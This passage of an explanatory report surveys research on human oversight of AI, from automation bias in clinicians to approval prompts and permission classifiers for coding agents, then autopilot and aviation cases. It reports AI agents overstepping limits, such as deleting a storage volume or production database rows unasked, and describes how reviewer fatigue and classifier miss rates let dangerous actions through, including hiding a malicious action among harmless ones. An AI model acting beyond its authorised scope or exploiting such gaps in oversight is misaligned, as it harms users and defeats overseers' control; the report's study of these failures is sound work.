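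A wider meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that combining people with AI improved results when the people outperformed the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors that uses this finding to argue for more autonomous medical AI. One co-author runs an AI health company, and another has invested in it and in OpenAI. Their argument is still consistent with the formula, and AI now outperforms doctors on many written cases. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 doctors who reviewed 302 of them.

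When people working with a more accurate AI do worse than it would alone, the reason is often that they reject correct advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* recounts a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists on a standard measure of accuracy, but showing them its results did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave the results too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found the same in an online fact-checking experiment, and attributed it largely to people's overconfidence in their own information. Their participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, which made their own contribution worse.

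Rajpurkar proposes dividing cases between the AI and doctors instead of having both read every case. The AI would read the cases it was confident about, and doctors would read the rest, seeing its advice only when they were unsure. This would prevent many wrongful rejections of the AI's advice, but it relies on the AI's confidence being justified. If a fault like the one in the heartbeat experiment left the AI confident and wrong, no doctor would see the affected cases.

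### What makes people rely on advice

People should rely more on advice that is more accurate, but they can only respond to the accuracy they perceive. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found that early experience of a system had little influence on how people judged its later output. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that the researchers had chosen but presented as extracted by an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others. This made no meaningful difference to how workers judged the other seven, four of which were wrong.

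The experiment measured two kinds of error. Beck and colleagues call rejecting a correct figure overcorrection, which corresponds to 1 − a. They call accepting a wrong figure undercorrection, which corresponds to 1 − b if rejecting a wrong figure counts as correcting it.

Workers caught far fewer errors when the errors were harder to check. They caught 82% of figures with a mistyped or invented value, which they could find by comparing the figure with the table. They caught about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar pattern in medicine, where people defer more to the AI as its answers become harder to confirm independently. This is a serious problem for human review, because organisations often most want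 a second opinion on the cases that are hardest to check.

People also reject an AI's figures less often when a rejection means extra work. Beck and colleagues required half of the workers to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. These workers rejected fewer wrong figures, as the researchers had predicted, but also fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and there was no difference in a fuller statistical model. The study's abstract presents the requirement as harmful, but it seems to involve a trade-off. The requirement might help with a more accurate AI, because the drop in wrongful rejections would matter more. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect.

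Workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures. They also rejected more correct figures, but over half of the scored figures were wrong, so rejecting more of them helped overall. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the sceptics might have been less accurate than other workers, so this result doesn't show that sceptics are generally better reviewers.

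Time pressure has a less consistent effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The experts had limited time for half of the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but they also showed automation bias, giving up a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI, at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical specialties found rates of 6% to 11%.

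These rates measure something narrower than the mammography results, which look much worse. The narrower rates leave out cases in which the expert would have been wrong anyway and didn't correct the AI's error, all of which count towards 1 − b.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. It also increased the influence of the AI's number. Researchers often measure such influence as the weight of advice:

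weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

The weight a person gives to advice can be measured by how far they move from their initial estimate towards the advice. An expert who first says 40%, sees 60% from the AI and settles on 50% has moved half the distance, which is a weight of 0.5. People typically move about 30% of the way. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate counted nearly as much as the expert's own. They call this anchoring, which means giving too much weight to a number one has just seen. But averaging two independent estimates is often sensible, so a weight near one half is not necessarily a mistake unless the AI's estimate is clearly worse. Other experiments have found that people rely less on automation when they are short of time, so the effect probably depends on the task.

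The order in which people see advice also matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a skin-diagnosis study by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in August 2026, with nearly 800 participants ranging from laypeople to primary care physicians. Both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. In Everett's trial, however, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored about 9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. Both results can be right, because deference helps when the AI is better than the doctor, as it was in Everett's trial, and hurts when the AI is wrong.

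### Explanations

There is only weak evidence that an AI's explanations help people judge whether to believe it, though developers often hope they will. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that nearly all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but do not necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong. In one experiment that *AI Consilium* cites, a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of its output did not remove the effect.

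Xu's study shows how an explanation can work in both directions. When the AI was right, explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13%, more than any other type of explanation did. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy by about 21%, which was also the largest change. If both figures are percentage points from the same starting level, laypeople would benefit on average once the AI was right more than about 62% of the time:

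13p = 21(1 − p), so p = 21/34 ≈ 0.62

Many current systems would pass that test, but a system that does well on average can still harm individual people, for example by convincing someone that a melanoma is harmless.

Physicians in the same study kept their accuracy when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, but medical students were more easily misled. Xu interprets this to mean that experts compare an explanation with what they already know, while other people treat it as part of the evidence. That seems plausible, but the mammography and heartbeat results make it unwise to assume that doctors resist wrong advice in every specialty.

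Explanations are more useful when they make an answer easier to check. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem without help. If an explanation points to a cell in a table, for example, a reviewer can check the answer by looking at that cell. To check a paragraph about why a heartbeat sounds abnormal, the reviewer has to interpret the sound again, and may find it easier to accept the paragraph.

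### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another common remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts automatic acceptance and makes people think. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in single decisions, cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But in an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three cognitive forcing measures failed, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

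Having people decide before seeing the AI's advice also failed in the heartbeat experiment. Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. In the last block, when every recommendation was wrong, they scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's recommendation first scored 65%. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. With 24 people in each group, the size of this difference is uncertain, but there is no sign that deciding first helped. The accuracy of participants' initial answers had not declined across the blocks, so they must have changed correct answers after seeing the AI's recommendations.

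Deciding first reveals a disagreement, but it does not tell the person who is right. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone, believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their errors are independent. When they disagree about a yes-or-no diagnosis, one of them must be right:

- AI right and doctor wrong: 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.24
- AI wrong and doctor right: 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03

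The AI would be right in 89% of these disagreements (0.24 out of 0.27), so a doctor who believed the 96% figure would be sensible to accept its answer. If the AI's real accuracy had fallen to 50%, it would be right in only 25% of disagreements, and the doctor should keep their own answer. Nobody had told the participants about the fall. Their confidence in their own answers dropped although their unassisted accuracy did not, which suggests that many took the disagreements as evidence that they were wrong.

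This may explain much of the variation between studies. Deciding first should help when people know enough to get the answer right and can check the disputed point, such as a figure in a table or a rule they know well. It should help much less when they have only an outdated accuracy figure and an uncertain impression of their own.

Asking doctors for their own answer first can also lead them to wrongly reject the AI's advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that doctors often dismiss accurate recommendations in favour of their first impressions, and stating a first impression may strengthen their attachment to it. The doctor's answers can also influence the AI's. In Everett's trial, the AI received the doctor's answers before giving a second opinion. In a sample of those cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list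 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore needs to keep the doctor and the AI from seeing each other's answers until both have answered.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the measures that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome, so a busy department may not keep using them. Having doctors decide first might still help them maintain their skills, but that is separate from catching current errors.

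### Warning people about particular recommendations

A more promising approach is to indicate which recommendations deserve suspicion. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, ran a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training each diagnosed six cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also received a nudge that showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set realistic general expectations, and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

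Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is roughly half the loss that flawed advice caused in the 2025 trial, although the two trials used different models and doctors. The nudge combined a general accuracy figure with a specific warning, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. The specific warning seems more likely to have helped, because only it showed doctors where to look.

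The warning is also a second piece of AI advice, and doctors can rely on it too much. If the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light will appear beside a wrong diagnosis and give the doctor more reason to accept it. Errors that researchers plant in ChatGPT's answers may be easier for other models to detect than its natural errors, since models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. A trial with natural errors would be a better test, especially if researchers also counted how often an unnecessary red light led doctors to reject a correct diagnosis.

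## How people approve or block the actions of AI agents

People who use an AI agent leave most decisions to it, whereas a doctor who reads an AI's diagnosis still has to decide what is wrong with the patient. Some of the agent's decisions come back to the user as approval prompts, each of which lets the user allow or refuse one proposed action. With a coding agent, the action is often a shell command, which is a text instruction to the computer's operating system.

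Approving actions differs from taking advice in several ways. An agent can produce dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, nearly all of them harmless. If one in 1,000 were dangerous and a developer answered 100 a day, a dangerous one would come up about every two working weeks, and the developer would be right to approve all the others. Each prompt also gives the person little information, because it shows a command instead of the command's effects on files, as Zhong and colleagues note. Refusing immediately stops the agent or forces it to find another way, while approving lets the work continue.

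*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goals. A common result is approval fatigue, in which people keep approving prompts but stop paying close attention to them.

### How people answer prompts in practice

The largest body of usage data comes from Claude Code. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported 93% in March. The high rate does not prove that users are careless, since a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was safe. When Claude presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. That suggests they read plans more closely than permission prompts, but it is weak evidence that they catch danger, because people can also reject a plan for being slow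 or missing the point.

Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule, which lets matching shell commands run without a prompt. By Anthropic's count, 5% had rules that allow any command, and another 43% had rules that allow any program in languages such as Python, which is much the same in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

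Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software should not treat them as a stable preference. A "don't ask again" button treats an approval as a stable preference by applying it to every later request of the same kind.

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing code does not replace reviewing actions, because a command can delete data or expose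 a password without leaving any trace in the code.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the survey can't show that hearing about incidents makes anyone careless. But the results give employers little reason to expect warnings alone to make people read prompts.

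### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a second model that allows or blocks actions in place of the user.

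The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Fatigue from the session can't explain most of those approvals, because the testers had answered few prompts by then. It seems more likely that they expected prompts to be routine or didn't care what happened to a test environment.

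That second possibility is the study's main weakness. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, whereas a developer with a live database might check commands more carefully. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers would catch such commands at work, although they would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did to match the classifier. Another weakness is that Anthropic sells the product.

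Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. It used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may be doing riskier work.

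People did much better in an experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an AI personal assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these.

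Several differences probably contributed. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were overreach, and the task ended after 18 actions. A sensible user also wouldn't always block overreach. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach but would bother few people. Yan's figure therefore can't show how often people would catch a destructive command among hundreds of harmless ones.

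### Whether two checkers are better than one

If people and classifiers both miss things, a company might use both. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that even an imperfect AI can add a lot of safety as a second check on people, because a hazard gets through only if both miss it. Suppose a person spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%. The share that both miss is:

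0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

Together they would catch 94%, 14 percentage points more than the person alone. This calculation assumes that their errors are independent. Radpour acknowledges that errors can coincide, especially when people defer to the AI, but expects an advisory AI's errors to be largely uncorrelated with lapses in human attention.

Anthropic's study makes it possible to test this assumption because the classifier and the testers judged the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that testers blocked. The other numbers in this table can be calculated from the totals.

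| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If their errors had been independent, the share that both missed would have been:

(910 / 1,053) × (116 / 1,053) ≈ 0.095

The pair would then have caught 90.5% of the commands. In fact at least one of them blocked 943, or 89.6%.

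The shortfall looks small because the classifier missed so few commands. If the testers' misses were independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it missed. They caught 6, or 5%, compared with 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked. If every trial were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. However, Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it planted, and the evidence is weaker if most of the classifier's misses involved the same few. The likely explanation is that some commands look harmless to both people and classifiers, which would make this a common-cause failure.

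Whether the second checker brings a large gain depends on which one was there first. Adding the classifier to the testers raised the catch rate by 76 points, from 13.6% to 89.6%, which supports Radpour's case for AI as a check on people. Adding the testers to the classifier raised it by 0.6 points. Even with independent errors, it would have risen by only 1.5 points. The general rule is:

gain = (share the first checker misses) × (share of those misses the second checker catches)

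In Radpour's examples, the first checker misses a fifth or more of the hazards and the second catches most of those. When the testers came second, the first checker missed less than a fifth of the hazards, and the testers did not catch most of those it missed. The testers might do even worse in practice, since people may look less carefully at a command they know a classifier has already approved.

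The 89.6% figure also depends on either checker being able to block a command on its own. If the classifier could only refer suspicious commands to a person, and people judged them as the testers did, people would have stopped only the 137 commands that both the classifier and the testers blocked, or 13%.

A clear warning would probably improve on that, but referring actions to a person without one may not help much. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% when they reviewed every action, and the difference could be due to chance. The prompts described the actions the same way in both versions.

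### Where checking breaks down

People can also fail when they take the time to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect, an error that passed the checks, in the other two. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions. They did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more.

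People fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Among the failures with a confidence rating, 79% had a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, so people were usually confident when they were wrong. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did any checking beyond the required check | 33 | 32 |
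| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it after going through these stages | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 | 18 |

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose this error because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

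Most people did some extra checking, but in 23 cases the checks were only general, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five more cases, people tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect, and in another five they produced evidence of the defect but misread it. People did not check more often in the second round, but they recognised many more defects. This may be because they had seen their earlier results or had more practice, and the defects also varied greatly in difficulty.

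A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for approval prompts, because hundreds of harmless requests may separate two dangerous ones.

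Participants also took longer when they caught the defect, spending an average of 10.8 minutes per task compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed it. The participants who approved every action in Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each. Checking code is harder than judging whether to buy travel insurance, but spending ten minutes on each of 100 prompts a day would take almost 17 hours.

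### When more prompts make a system less safe

If attention runs out, an unnecessary prompt can do harm by using up attention that a later one needs. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a guard, which is software that gives each proposed action a risk score. The guard lets low-scoring actions through and escalates the rest, meaning that it sends them to a human reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is:

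r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before fatigue sets in. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching one falls to 60% after 45 reviews and to 20% after 65, where it stays.

Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge.

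| Capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that escalates too few actions lets dangerous ones through, while one that escalates too many tires the human reviewer, who then lets them through. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones that need review. A guard that escalates fewer routine actions would resist this attack for longer.

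This is a simulation, and Turan states that the result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue. The reviewer in the model starts out perfect and never recovers with rest, but Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early on and about 5% later. With reviewers like that, saving their attention could raise the share they catch by at most about 12 points on the actions they see, so the quality of the guard would matter much more. Turan's guard also can't block anything by itself, so it depends entirely on the reviewer. Still, the model shows why a company shouldn't assume that adding prompts can only make an agent safer.

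### Asking people less often

Sandboxes reduce permission prompts by limiting what an agent can reach and letting it work within those limits without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use. A sandbox works just as well on the hundredth command as on the first. But Anthropic's documentation warns that a sandboxed agent can still leak any data it can read if it has network access, and can still alter project files if the sandbox lets it write to them.

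Users can also set rules in advance. In the third version of Yan's experiment, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but participants and their rules blocked only 39.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved two-thirds of those actions. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, though the experiment can't show this. Total time did not clearly fall, because setting up the rules took time.

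Reviewing a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one, made while changing direction is still easy. It suits the problems developers meet most often. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Plan review is weaker against actions the agent improvises. PocketOS's agent decided to delete a storage volume only after it came across a mismatched credential, so a plan written at the start would probably not have mentioned the deletion.

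*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching an agent instead of approving each action can work when the agent gradually goes off course, but it would not have stopped the single request that deleted PocketOS's database.

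### What automated screening leaves to people

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the default for Claude Code in the terminal and the VS Code editor. As Anthropic described it in March, fixed rules let the agent read files and edit files inside the project, and a classifier evaluates most other actions. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous, or the content the agent has read, which might contain an attack.

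The classifier misses some kinds of danger more often than others. The figures below come from Anthropic, except the last, which comes from a test by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*.

| Actions tested | Number | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands planted among the testers' prompts | 1,053 | 11% |
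| Real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% |
| Actions outside limits that the user had mostly left unstated | 24 | 54% |

These tests used different versions of the classifier, and the last two are small. With 52 actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The order still makes sense, because the later rows depend more on what the user meant. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

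Yang and colleagues tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets, without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Across the three products, the checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the intended limits. The benchmark's tasks are deliberately vague about those limits, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

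Of the 143 actions outside the limits, 132 broke a rule that was not in the user's request or in anything the agent had read. A human reviewer would have missed many of them too, unless they were the person who had the rule in mind. Stronger models did not consistently do better. The researchers then added a short statement of what the agent could change, such as only the user's files, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

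| Product | Missed without the statement | Missed with it | Legitimate actions blocked without it | Legitimate actions blocked with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's 67% differs from the earlier 54% because the checker sometimes made different decisions about the same action. Agents that had the statement from the start proposed no action outside the limits in 384 runs.

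A user can therefore contribute most before the agent starts, by specifying whose files it may change, in which environment, and what it must leave alone. Yang and colleagues took their statements from the answer key, so nothing was missing. Real users will forget things, and most of Yan's participants avoided committing themselves in advance. Checkers also don't always block actions that they rate as poorly authorised. In one run with the statements, Codex's checker gave 30 medium-risk actions that rating but approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible.

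Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Many of those blocks may be false alarms. In March the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and caught 83% of the real cases in which Claude went too far. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, it would block about five harmless actions for every dangerous one. Users who notice the false alarms may learn to override the classifier as readily as they approved the old prompts.

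Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but its own study gives little reason to trust that review if it is just one more approval prompt in a long session. Review is more likely to work if such changes are rare, the reviewer can see what each one will alter, and someone has set aside time to test the part most likely to be wrong.

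## Attention, taking over control and the loss of skill

An approval prompt at least interrupts people when their judgement is needed, but an aircraft's autopilot or a chemical plant's control system can run for hours without human input. The operator has to notice when something goes wrong and take over. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial plants, explained why people do this badly.

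### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can. This leaves operators with the tasks the designers did not know how to automate, mostly watching the machine and dealing with its failures. These are the hardest parts of the job, and operators used to learn them through routine work that is now automated. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

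Bainbridge's argument involves three mechanisms, the fastest of which is the loss of attention. She cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

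An operator who does notice a problem must then work out what is going on. Bainbridge observed that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they formed predictions about what it would do next, which they couldn't have done from a glance at the instruments. An operator who must act immediately has no time to form these predictions.

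Skill decays more slowly. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner and be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

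A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. An alarm can regain an operator's attention but can't restore a skill, and simulator practice won't keep anybody alert through a quiet night. Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds. She wrote that engineers should not build the plant if they can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

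### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering, but the driver remains responsible for the car and must be ready to take over at any moment. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried it and reported missing motorway exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes his message and describes the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, which happened a few weeks later. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

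The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly on. According to the Tesla news site Teslarati, the agency set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. NHTSA found a pattern of avoidable crashes involving hazards that an attentive driver would have seen. At least 13 crashes were fatal and involved misuse that Tesla could have foreseen.

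These figures suggest that drivers often failed as a backup. They can't show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous, because they don't include the distance driven with it or a comparison with ordinary driving. NHTSA partly blamed the drivers' failures on how the car monitored them. Alerts to keep hands on the wheel are a crude check on attention, since a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. The agency called Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged "weak" (quoted by the car site InsideEVs) and considered it unsuitable for software that drivers could use so freely. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the agency's finding of a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

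In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on automated steering, and eventually suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues point out that the update came without training and that drivers could ignore the written instructions and some of the safety features. NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024 (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024) and opened another to examine whether the recall had worked.

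A later NHTSA investigation looked at the software Tesla uses to detect when its cameras' view has degraded. Tesla added this software as part of a
change that began in 2021, when it started replacing its combination of radar and cameras with cameras alone. If the software misses the problem, it can't warn the driver to take over. Tesla began work on an update to the software on 28 June 2024, the day after reporting a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier.

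In June 2026 the agency opened a special investigation after a Tesla using an automated driving feature hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside (ABC News, *Top auto regulator opens special probe*, 2026). That September, a lawmaker urged the agency to act on misuse of Autopilot and Tesla's more ambitious Full Self-Driving software (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026).

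Even a timely alert may leave a driver very little time, since a car at 70 mph travels about 94 metres in three seconds. Drivers have an easier task than Bainbridge's plant operators, because most of what they need to know is visible through the windscreen. But they have to be looking, and the operator in the Tempe crash looked up only about a second before impact. Experience with better systems may make inattention worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable system carried their trust over to other systems, which might be less capable.

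### Mode confusion in Airbus and Boeing aircraft

An operator can pay full attention and still be wrong about what the automation is doing. This is called mode confusion. For example, a driver might believe that the car is steering itself when the steering function is off. NHTSA notes that reducing mode confusion was one aim of Tesla's recall.

Airliners are a useful comparison because their pilots have far more training than drivers, and because the two main manufacturers take opposite approaches. Airbus sets hard limits that prevent pilots from manoeuvring the plane in ways that would damage it or make it uncontrollable. Boeing sets soft limits, which pilots are warned about but can exceed.

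Each approach has failed when the automation did something its pilots did not expect. On Air France Flight 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew then put the plane into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift, and did not recognise it despite a stall warning. Kahn and colleagues attribute this partly to the many other alerts. Bainbridge had argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, but had also warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse operators. The Air France crew knew that the autopilot was off but still did not understand what the plane was doing.

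Airbus's protections may also have contributed to the crash by making stalls so rare that pilots had little practice in handling them. This is Bainbridge's argument about skill, and some critics made it afterwards. The effect of this lack of practice is hard to separate from the effect of the alerts, because nobody can tell from one accident how a better-practised crew would have coped with the same cockpit.

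Boeing's failure was almost the reverse. It had not fully explained MCAS, the 737 MAX software meant to keep the plane stable and prevent stalls, to pilots. They could override it, in keeping with Boeing's philosophy, but the power to override a system is of limited use to pilots who don't know what it is doing. Two crashes killed 346 people, and a third flight narrowly avoided crashing. The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on the three flights, and that none of their responses matched what Boeing had assumed when it assessed the hazard.

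Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither philosophy is inherently safer and that both work when manufacturers apply them consistently and explain any exceptions. That seems fair, although a few famous accidents aren't enough to show which design is safer. Automation has made flying safer overall, so these cases are evidence of its remaining risks rather than a reason to remove it.

### The studies of colonoscopy

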